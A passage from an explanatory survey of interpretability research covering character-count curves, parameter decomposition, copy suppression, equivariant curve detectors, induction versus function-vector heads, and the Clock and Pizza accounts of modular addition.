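A list of features may be a true description, and researchers can obtain it automatically, but it is more complicated than necessary if the features have further structure that nobody has noticed. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complexity a "complexity tax".

The paper doesn't measure this added complexity, but we can estimate where most of it comes from. Suppose ten features represent the line width, as ten represent the count. A description of one boundary head would then list 100 interaction strengths, one for each pair of a count feature and a width feature. The large ones would lie along a diagonal band, in a regular pattern like the table of sums modulo 10. The rotation replaces these 100 strengths with a rule. The description of the count itself shrinks less, because six dimensions and the shape of a curve replace ten feature directions.

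The geometric description also takes more work to find. It was feasible here because a character count is well understood and easy to vary. For a concept with no obvious scale, researchers might not know which curve or surface to look for.

How the model computes the character count stayed complicated even when described geometrically. Several heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends to the previous line break and gives a fixed estimate, based on an average of about four characters per token. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and gives a higher estimate, adjusted if those tokens are unusually long or short. The heads switch at different points in the line. Five of them together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

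Each head in the first layer produces nearly a straight line, so the model has to add up the outputs of several heads to get a curve. This part of the complexity therefore doesn't come from the choice of features. It is less clear whether the model needs so many heads, or whether dividing the attention layers differently would give a shorter account.

The geometric account also leaves out some exceptions. Certain counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the prompt about aluminum, it distracted these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect and a few, mainly ones used in code, had a large effect. They also didn't find out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

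### The curve in other models

The weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku are not public, so Sinii and Balagansky looked for the same structure in models with public weights (*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, 2026). They cut 1,000 documents into lines of up to 150 characters. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they found features that respond to limited ranges of the character count and average activations that form a smooth curve.

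Their probes worked best in somewhat later layers than the original's, and never best in the first two layers. Three dimensions captured 94 to 98% of the variation in every model except GPT-2, whereas Haiku needed six for 95%. Both the models and the texts had changed, so it is hard to say what caused these differences.

GPT-2 had only a weak form of the curve, and even the largest GPT-2 model predicted just 20% of the line breaks correctly. Pythia-410m, a smaller model, predicted 64%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that differences in training data explain this. But the probe scores don't always match performance. Gemma-3-4B had a probe score of only 0.49, although models in its family predicted 64 to 75% of the breaks, and Pythia-160m scored 0.74 but predicted only 36%. The probes also can't show whether a model uses the curve.

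Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They too found a helix, in three dimensions that captured 96.8% of the variation. Removing those dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little effect.

Todd and colleagues then trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. This supports the geometric account, but when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error was still 12.9. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error more, to 4.6, but barely improved the helix. Llama evidently uses the curve, but most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in its activations, which the curve doesn't describe.

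### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up a network's weights instead of its activations. They applied their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Lee Sharkey, who also worked on the paper, discussed the method's predecessor in the interview about using as few objects as possible.

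The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the output. Several of them may combine into a larger component. The components should meet four requirements:

- Parameter faithfulness: together they add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimality: as few as possible are needed for any one input.
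- Mechanistic faithfulness: the output stays the same when we remove any combination of the components that an input doesn't need.
- Simplicity: each contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the strictest of these requirements. Suppose two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded parts at once would miss them. Removing only one changes the output, so under mechanistic faithfulness both are needed for that input.

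There are too many combinations to try, so the "adversarial" part of the method searches for the one that does the most damage. Training then makes the subcomponents more robust to it. To encourage simplicity, Bushnaq and colleagues also penalise subcomponents that are needed for too many inputs, since such a subcomponent might be doing two unrelated jobs.

The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed 205 on average at each token. With only the needed ones active, the prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore loses a fair amount of what the model learned.

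It also meets the third requirement only in part. The model's predictions diverged from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, and by 25 nats after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues think that more robustness is possible, but they don't want to require complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts that do almost nothing. They don't have a firm answer for how much is enough.

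### Mechanisms that span several heads

Researchers usually divide an attention layer into heads because the architecture does. In the second layer of Bushnaq and colleagues' model, one head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a "previous-token head". But several other heads also attend to the previous token, and this head also does other things.

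In the decomposition, by contrast, a single pair of subcomponents, one for queries and one for keys, directs the attention of several heads to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer made no noticeable difference.

The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last such boundary, at different distances in different heads. Both behaviours would have to be repeated several times in a description by heads, but each appears only once in a description by subcomponents.

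But the heads seem to differ in what information they pick up from the previous token, although Bushnaq and colleagues consider their evidence for this weak. A full account would still have to describe what each head passes on.

Some overlap remained even after the division into subcomponents. One mechanism in the layer detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Another detects the same phrases, as well as "there" or "here" followed by such a verb. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a better model could have had better detectors, but they don't know whether this model is too small or the layer too early for a cleaner solution. If the model itself has this overlap, its mechanism is untidy, and describing it with different parts won't change that.

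### Does a larger dictionary find more parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method, parameter decomposition, with transcoders, which imitate a network's MLP layers using a large dictionary of features. Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders are prone to feature splitting. When the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number in use grew almost in proportion. With parameter decomposition, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different definition of "in use") while the number available rose eightfold, from about 19,000 to 156,000. Accuracy and sparsity hardly changed either.

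The requirement of mechanistic faithfulness explains this. Suppose we split one mechanism into 100 narrow versions, one for each context. If we activate only the version that suits the current text, the output will be right. But the output must also stay right when we leave any of the other 99 on, since this text supposedly doesn't need them. Instead, their outputs would add up and ruin the prediction.

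The same requirement rules out a lookup table with one component for every training text. Such a table could reproduce every output, and someone could write it without examining the network's internals. Its entries would interfere with one another as soon as several were active.

A stable number of subcomponents doesn't mean that each is a separate mechanism. For example, a rotation in six dimensions can be a single mechanism, but it takes at least six rank-one matrices to represent. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents by description length, but they hadn't tuned it carefully and rarely used it. Their comparison of accuracy is also less decisive than their comparison of splitting. Parameter decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its usual training, but not when the training objectives matched.

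### Which description should be short?

Sparse autoencoders are meant to give a short description of a network's activations, and parameter decomposition is meant to give one of the weights that a given input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that we want a short description of the computation, including the nonlinear steps that turn inputs into outputs, which neither method quite targets.

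The description with the fewest parts may not be the easiest to explain. What a network does on an input might be described with two subcomponents whose effects combine in a complicated way inside an MLP, or with ten whose effects simply add up. Counting subcomponents favours the first description, even if the second is easier to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues say they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they regard their own penalties as stand-ins for one.

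Their graphs of how subcomponents influence one another have a similar limitation. A graph may show that one subcomponent strongly affects another on a particular prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. A small graph can therefore leave most of the computation unexplained.

### An earlier warning from bracket networks

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed what can go wrong when researchers examine parts one at a time. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, they trained small transformers on sequences of brackets. In a valid sequence, every bracket closes in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method puts each opening bracket on top of a stack and removes it when its matching closing bracket arrives. The top of the stack then determines which closing bracket may come next.

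Earlier researchers had reported attention heads that attended to the last unmatched opening bracket, as if reading the top of a stack. Wen and colleagues found that standard training usually doesn't produce this pattern. Their two-layer networks reached at least 97% accuracy with attention patterns that varied widely and often had no recognizable structure.

They proved that such networks can still use a simple principle. A matched pair of brackets has no effect on what may come later, so its two contributions should cancel. Let s(a, q) be the score that determines how much attention the network pays to bracket a when it has just read bracket q. For any matching opening bracket o and closing bracket c, and any two closing brackets q₁ and q₂, the condition is

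s(o, q₁) − s(c, q₁) = s(o, q₂) − s(c, q₂).

The ratio of the attention paid to o to the attention paid to c is then the same at every closing bracket, so a single choice of contributions makes the pair cancel everywhere. In the sequence "{[()", the round brackets cancel, leaving only "{" and "[". The MLP that follows can pick the deeper one and allow "]".

Attention spread evenly over all the brackets also meets the condition, since both sides are then zero. A researcher who looked only at the attention pattern would see nothing resembling bracket matching. The principle wouldn't be visible in any one weight matrix either, because it concerns how two matrices act together on the brackets' representations. When Wen and colleagues added a penalty that encouraged this balance during training, the networks did better on longer sequences, which suggests that the principle matters in practice.

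The attention pattern in Wen and colleagues' construction is simple, but a six-layer MLP performs the rest of the computation, so part of the complexity has moved there. They note that their results don't contradict research on whole circuits, which looks at how the parts work together.

### Signs that the parts are at fault

Gurnee and colleagues became suspicious when they saw families of similar features whose ranges shifted gradually and overlapped, with several active at once to different degrees. Features for separate facts, such as the capitals of Peru and France, wouldn't look like this, because they have no natural order and no range of inputs in which one gradually gives way to the other. If the average activations for many values also fit into a few dimensions, as they did for the 150 counts, it's a good guess that they lie on a curve or surface.

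These families are easy to overlook. Gurnee and colleagues first saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and examples of text that activated them didn't show how they differed. They found the pattern only when they systematically varied the line width. Sinii and Balagansky likewise found that automatically generated descriptions of such features often missed their role in counting.

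The list of features was still useful. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried using only probes and interventions, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities the model represented or where. For example, they hadn't expected the line width to appear only at the line breaks.

Another test is to change the size of the dictionary. If larger dictionaries keep splitting a feature into narrower versions, the method is probably responsible for much of the list. But a stable list can also be longer than necessary. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, yet the curve was a simpler description. Some features also split. Of three features that covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, one responded to lines of any width, one mainly to wide lines and one mainly near the limit. The last two may reflect distinctions that the model makes, in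 which case merging all three would lose information.

A warning sign is that one behaviour involves many attention heads and each of those heads takes part in several behaviours. This alone doesn't prove that better parts exist. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, the case for dividing the model differently became strong when removing one subcomponent changed the same behaviour across several heads. In Haiku, the strongest support for the geometric account was that it predicted additional boundary heads before anyone had found them.

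## When do separate oddities turn out to be one mechanism?

Successful predictions, like that of the extra boundary heads, are also the best test of a claim that several odd findings have a single cause. Anyone can group findings under a common name. A common mechanism, however, has to predict what the network does on inputs and tasks from which nobody derived it. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi's unification score has a similar aim, since it rewards the connections that an explanation predicts.)

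### Seven classes of heads

In 2022, Wang and colleagues described the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and sorted its 26 attention heads into seven classes. The circuit, as they described it, had several oddities. In the table, "S" stands for the subject, whose name occurs twice.

| Class | What its heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | pass information about a name to the token after it |
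| Duplicate token heads | detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | also detect the repetition, using what the previous token heads passed on |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name movers (3) | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name movers (2) | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers (8) | copy the name only when researchers knock out the regular name movers |

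The remaining nine heads belong to the first three classes. Most of the table fits the short procedure of listing the names, dropping the repeated one and giving the other. But nobody designing a circuit for this task would include the negative heads or the backups.

Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended to a single name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative heads scored 98% on the same test once the sign of their output was reversed, so they seemed to be name movers with the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads may help the model hedge, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. That would explain why such heads exist, but not what they respond to outside sentences about names.

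Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines why GPT-2 small fails on some prompts, and counts 79.7% of the answers in its own run as correct. Wang and colleagues found that the right name ranked above the other name in 99.3% of their sentences, so the success rate seems to depend a lot on the prompts or the scoring.

### Copy suppression

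A year later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the two negative heads, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), on ordinary web text. Earlier layers often predict that a word from the text will come up again. The paper found that L10H7's main role is to lower the logits of such words, whether or not they are names. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love". L10H7 attends back to "love" in the text and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

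The same steps explain what L10H7 does in the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already occurred, so L10H7 lowers that prediction. The head works against the right answer because the right answer in this task is always a name that appeared earlier in the sentence.

McDougall and colleagues checked this against the head's weights, one token at a time. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token would put it among the ten the head lowers most. For 96%, predicting the token would make the head attend to it more than to any other. In real text, which is messier than these calculations assume, a token that the head attended to strongly was among the ten it lowered most in 78% of cases.

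They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Of its output, they kept only the part that lowers those tokens' own logits. Let D_CS be the average change this makes to the model's predictions, and D₀ the change when they replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the output with an average. (They measured both as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.) The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

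1 − D_CS / D₀ = 76.9%.

Restricting only what the head reads preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part concerns the head's output. The test also didn't change how strongly the head attends to the selected tokens, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

The mechanism also had to work on different inputs. Earlier research had found "anti-induction" heads, which suppress the token that an induction head would promote. Researchers can detect them by giving the model a sequence of random tokens, with no names or grammar, and then repeating it. During the repeat, earlier parts of the model predict each token by copying, so a head that suppresses copies should push against the correct continuation. L10H7 did this more than any other head in GPT-2 small.

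In several other models too, heads that showed more of one behaviour tended to show more of the other. But McDougall and colleagues report this correlation only for heads with positive scores on both tests, which leaves out heads that show only one behaviour. In GPT-2 Medium, their calculation from the weights identified two of the three heads that most oppose the right name. They found weaker signs of copy suppression in the Pythia models, and they don't claim to understand the mechanism in either GPT-2 Medium or Pythia.

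It is still unclear why training produces such a head. L10H7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident, which fits the idea of hedging. McDougall and colleagues caution that this may be a side effect. The head may instead have formed to correct indiscriminate copying by earlier layers.

### What copy suppression leaves unexplained

When researchers ablate part of a network, later parts sometimes make up for the loss. This is called self-repair, and the names circuit was the first known example. Copy suppression predicts some self-repair even in a network without backup parts. Once the name movers are ablated, the model predicts the right answer, "Mary", less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less and the margin between the two names partly recovers.

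To measure this, McDougall and colleagues knocked out the name movers and recorded how much each later head c contributed to the margin before (x_c) and after (y_c). The head's share of the self-repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i),

where the sum is over all the later components. Suppose the negative heads contribute −2 before the knockout and −1 after it, while the backup heads go from 0 to 1.5. The total repair is 2.5, and the negative heads supply 1 of it, or 40%. The measured share of the two negative heads was 39%.

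Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produces backups. The Pythia models were trained without dropout but still show some copy suppression, so at least this kind of self-repair can arise without it.

"Self-repair" covers at least two mechanisms, because backup heads work differently from negative heads. When the name movers predict a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit. Backup heads raise the logit of a name they attend to, but they attend less to the predicted name. Knocking out the name movers reverses both changes in attention, and each reversal raises the right answer's logit.

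McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads detect the name movers' prediction in the same way. Each token has a direction in the activations that directly raises its logit. Removing the correct name's direction from the name movers' output made little difference to most backup heads, so those heads must respond to something else in that output. Even the negative heads depended partly on other directions.

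Copy suppression explains most of what one negative head does and over a third of the self-repair. The backup heads remain a separate oddity and are still evidence against the strong form of the minimal-mechanism assumption.

### Ten copies of a curve detector

In copy suppression, one head caused several oddities. A simplification can also come from finding that many separate parts follow one pattern. The best-known case is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Ten of its neurons detect curves, each in a different orientation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes them as rotated copies of the same detector. To test this, one can rotate an image that activates one of the neurons and check whether the others respond in turn.

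The mathematical name for such a symmetry is equivariance. Let x be a patch of an image, f(x) the list of the ten neurons' activations, and g a rotation by one step. Then, at least approximately,

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

On the left, we rotate the image and then look at the neurons. On the right, we look at the neurons first and then move each activation one place along the list.

The weights have the same symmetry. A curve detector receives positive weights from earlier detectors for the same orientation and negative weights from those for the opposite one. If T rotates both neurons by the same angle, the weights from neuron a to neuron b satisfy

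W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

provided that we rotate the spatial pattern of the weights as well. With ten evenly spaced orientations in each layer, there are 100 pairs of neurons but only ten differences in orientation, so ten patterns of weights are enough. The rows of the table of sums have the same kind of regularity.

The full curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Rohin Shah, summarising the research in the Alignment Newsletter, estimates that symmetry reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of 1,000 parameters. Ten rotations of the curve detectors would alone give a factor of ten. Many of the neurons that feed them also come in transformed copies, but Shah doesn't break the figure down further.

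The researchers used what they had learned to build a curve detector by hand. According to Shah, one of them set the weights without looking at the original network. *Curve Circuits* (2021) finds that the hand-built neurons respond approximately like the natural ones to artificial images of curves in a range of sizes and orientations. Unlike the natural neurons, they didn't handle colours and textures well. Some of the 50,000 parameters presumably deal with these, so the short account leaves out part of what the network does.

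This simplification shortens the explanation, but the network still contains ten sets of weights. Whether the network has one mechanism for curves or ten depends on how we count. Convolutional networks such as InceptionV1 already avoid a similar repetition by applying the same weights at every position in an image, whereas an ordinary network has to learn separate copies of a detector for different positions.

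Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. If the families in InceptionV1 were real, similar ones should form in this network. It did learn counterparts to many of them, including detectors for curves, boundaries and fur. They count this as a successful prediction, but it's fairly weak evidence because they matched the families by eye and the network, which they hadn't tuned, classified images very badly.

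### The missing orientations

Olah and colleagues also list exceptions. Some families have gaps where a rotated copy should be, and a neuron may have slightly different connections from the others in its family. Anyone who treats the copies as exact will overlook these differences.

Some of the gaps later turned out to come from describing the network in terms of neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations. Some of the resulting features matched the known curve neurons, and others detected curves at orientations that had no neuron of their own. The rotational pattern implied that detectors should exist at those orientations, and superposition had probably hidden them.

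Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the feature for both curves became weaker and the other two stronger. Gorton suspects that the feature for both curves was a failure of the autoencoder. That would fit the symmetry, but sparsity penalties can also split features that the network doesn't separate, so this experiment can't show whether Gorton is right. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers its results as examples rather than a systematic survey.

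Families like these are the main reason Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives for hoping that people could understand a model with millions of features. A database with many entries can still be easy to understand if the entries share a structure. Olah says that superposition has made such structure harder to find in language models, but mentions neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language, such as the same word in English or German. The features for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a more recent example. Shah wondered whether this kind of symmetry is common to all networks or specific to vision, and a few cases in language models aren't enough to tell.

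### Induction heads and in-context learning

A much more ambitious simplification has held up less well. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined induction heads only by the way they continue repeated sequences. It then argued that these heads play a major role in this kind of learning much more generally, including in large models.

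Part of the evidence came from small models, where induction heads formed during training at the same time as in-context learning improved, and removing the heads made in-context learning worse. Induction heads also help detect the repeated name in the names circuit, so models reuse them for more than one purpose.

But literal copying can't explain every case. If a prompt pairs Peru with Lima and Japan with Tokyo, and then gives France, the answer, Paris, isn't in the prompt to be copied. A different mechanism, the function vector, could explain this. Researchers obtain one by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for the same task. Adding the result to the model's activations can make it perform the task on a prompt without useful examples.

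*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reported an early sign that not all the heads involved were induction heads. In GPT-J, several of them attended to the example answers in a prompt, as induction heads would, but did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head two scores. The induction score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the right earlier token when a random sequence repeats. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer taught the task, replaced the head's output with its average output over correct prompts, and measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer.

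In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. In the others, the two top groups overlapped by only 5 to 15%. Still, the scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This relation could mislead anyone who removed one group without considering the other. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt performance on tasks with ten examples in the prompt more than removing random heads did. They then repeated the experiment but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage.

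The choice of tasks probably favours function-vector heads somewhat, because Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads for their effect on such prompts and the induction heads for their attention to random tokens. But they used 19 separate tasks for the final comparison, and how they selected the heads doesn't easily explain why the remaining induction heads mattered no more than random heads.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

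Yin and Steinhardt trace most of the disagreement to a shared label. The 2022 research had measured in-context learning by comparing a model's prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Yin and Steinhardt write the difference as

prediction error at the 50th token − prediction error at the 500th token,

so that a higher value means a greater benefit from a longer text. Names and phrases recur in long texts, so it makes sense that copying would help. On this measure, induction heads did matter more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank in larger models. On tasks with examples in the prompt, the order was reversed. Researchers had been using one name for two abilities, and evidence about one of them did not carry over to the other.

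Model size also mattered. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of heads had similar effects on the tasks. Researchers had studied small models because they are easier to analyze, and a general account based on them looked better than it would have in larger ones.

Function vectors are not yet a complete replacement. The score identifies heads by what their output does in another prompt, but doesn't show how they work out the task from the examples. Saying that function-vector heads drive in-context learning is therefore still partly just naming the heads that matter. Gao and Gao's later account of storage and retrieval does propose steps for working out the task, but they tested it on only one kind of task, which used made-up labels.

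The two kinds of heads may also have a common history. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change. Performance on the tasks began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, so the early timing evidence was correct, but it didn't show which mechanism a fully trained model relies on.

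Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. The first is that induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads may combine induction with something else. In that case, function-vector heads that show no sign of induction should matter less, yet removing them still did a lot of harm. If induction heads are a necessary first stage, removing them during training should prevent or delay the formation of function-vector heads. They leave that experiment to future research.

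## What settles a dispute between two explanations of the same network?

Yin and Steinhardt were comparing explanations of large language models, which nobody understands completely. Researchers have also disagreed about tiny networks trained on a single mathematical operation. In two well-known cases, both sides ran careful tests and it still wasn't easy to tell which explanation was right, even though we know a correct method for such a task and can list every possible input.

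### Adding by rotation

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain how a network can add. Each hour on a clock face takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* contrasts this with a slide rule, where the numbers lie along a straight line.

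The network works with coordinates instead of angles. Let w be the angle of one step, here 30 degrees. The network represents each number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), so 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1). The standard formulas for adding angles,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y,

turn these into (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30 degrees. Each possible answer c then gets the score

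cos(w(a + b − c)).

The right answer scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

If the modulus p is larger, neighbouring answers would be almost tied on a single circle, as neighbouring character counts would be in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These networks therefore also use several circles at once. Each circle has its own step between consecutive numbers, 360° × k/p, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks adds modulo 59 and has a circle with k = 17. Numbers that differ by 7 are next to each other on that circle, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59.

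Researchers largely agree that the circles appear. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies as evidence for them and calls them a robust regularity. The dispute is about how the network gets from two points on a circle to their sum.

### Clock and Pizza

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues concluded that a small transformer follows the formulas above. The formulas multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to the attention mechanism. Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Clock.

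They then trained a transformer whose attention was fixed, so that it always weighted the two numbers equally and couldn't multiply them in this way, but it still learned to add. They explain this with a second algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the two points. The average of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, and their average lies at 195 degrees. Doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is again the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. The slices around these lines give the algorithm its name.

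The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock face, so their average is exactly at the centre. So are the averages of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9, although the three sums differ. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the average from the centre. The right answer scores 0.71 for 5 + 8, only 0.26 for 10 + 3, and zero for 1 + 7. More circles help, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With only one circle left in place, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

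Zhong and colleagues tested where the two formulas' predictions differ. For each of the three main circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs, on a scale where 0 means entirely and 1 means not at all. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention, as the Pizza predicts, and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention, which is closer to the Clock. Some networks seemed to run both algorithms at once, and others used neither.

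The network with fixed attention also had three further circles, on which opposite pairs from the main circles were close together. These circles could have repaired the weakness, but they contributed little to the predictions and gave the right answer only 16.7% of the time on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they formed early in training and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. Someone who looked only at how the network represents its inputs would have counted six circles, although the network mainly uses three.

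Yip and colleagues later showed how ordinary neurons can produce the Pizza's scores. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, summarise the result. Each neuron adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b, both shifted by an angle φ, and contributes to the score of c with the weight cos(wc + 2φ). If the shifts of many neurons are spread evenly around the circle, their sum approximates an integral:

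∫ cos(wc + 2φ) × ReLU[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)] dφ.

This integral equals the Pizza's score up to a constant factor. The neurons only add the two inputs, and the ReLU supplies the nonlinear step.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the different networks all use one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact version finds a number from its remainders. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer modulo 12 must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is therefore 1, the only number on both lists.

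Each of these lists is a coset, here a set of evenly spaced numbers. The number 59 has no useful cosets because it is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. On the circle with k = 17, the numbers closest to 1 are 8 and 53, followed by 15 and 46. Neurons for different frequencies pick out different sets, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them. Clock and Pizza would then be two ways to carry out the same plan, just as programmers can implement the same search procedure with different data structures.

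The account predicts that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus n. McCracken and colleagues prove that m random frequencies give at least an even chance of a clear winner if

m > 2 ln n / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where a clear winner beats every other answer by more than a share δ of its own score. For δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough when n = 59, and eight when n = 5,900. They trained networks with many different moduli, and the number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve closely.

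The proof is weaker support than it seems, because it assumes only that the scores are sums of cos(w(a + b − c)) at random frequencies. That is the Clock's own formula, so a network that ran the Clock would also need only a few frequencies.

The neurons are better evidence. In every architecture, almost all neurons in the first layer received the sum of one cosine of a and one cosine of b, even in networks that researchers had classed as Clocks. When McCracken and colleagues replaced all the neurons' inputs with fitted sums of this form in networks made only of MLP layers, accuracy stayed at 100%. With n = 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. But they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that don't, so McCracken and colleagues dropped their original hypothesis that networks use the exact theorem.

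Some results are still unexplained. A network with a single MLP layer and no trained embedding of its inputs uses every possible frequency (29 for n = 59). Adding a second layer or a trained embedding reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. In deeper transformers, neurons after the first layer also contain terms in cos(w(a + b)), so the simple sums don't describe them completely.

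Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim based on one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock networks. They grouped its neurons by frequency and studied the inputs to each group as a whole. The pairs of numbers filled a disc, which is what averaging produces. They would have landed on a circle if attention had already added the angles. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. The neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a dependence on distance that was supposed to identify the Pizza.

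Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same pattern in hundreds of trained networks. Networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention were almost alike, though the difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. They also found a second shape, a torus (the surface of a ring), in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The disc is a flattened version of this torus.

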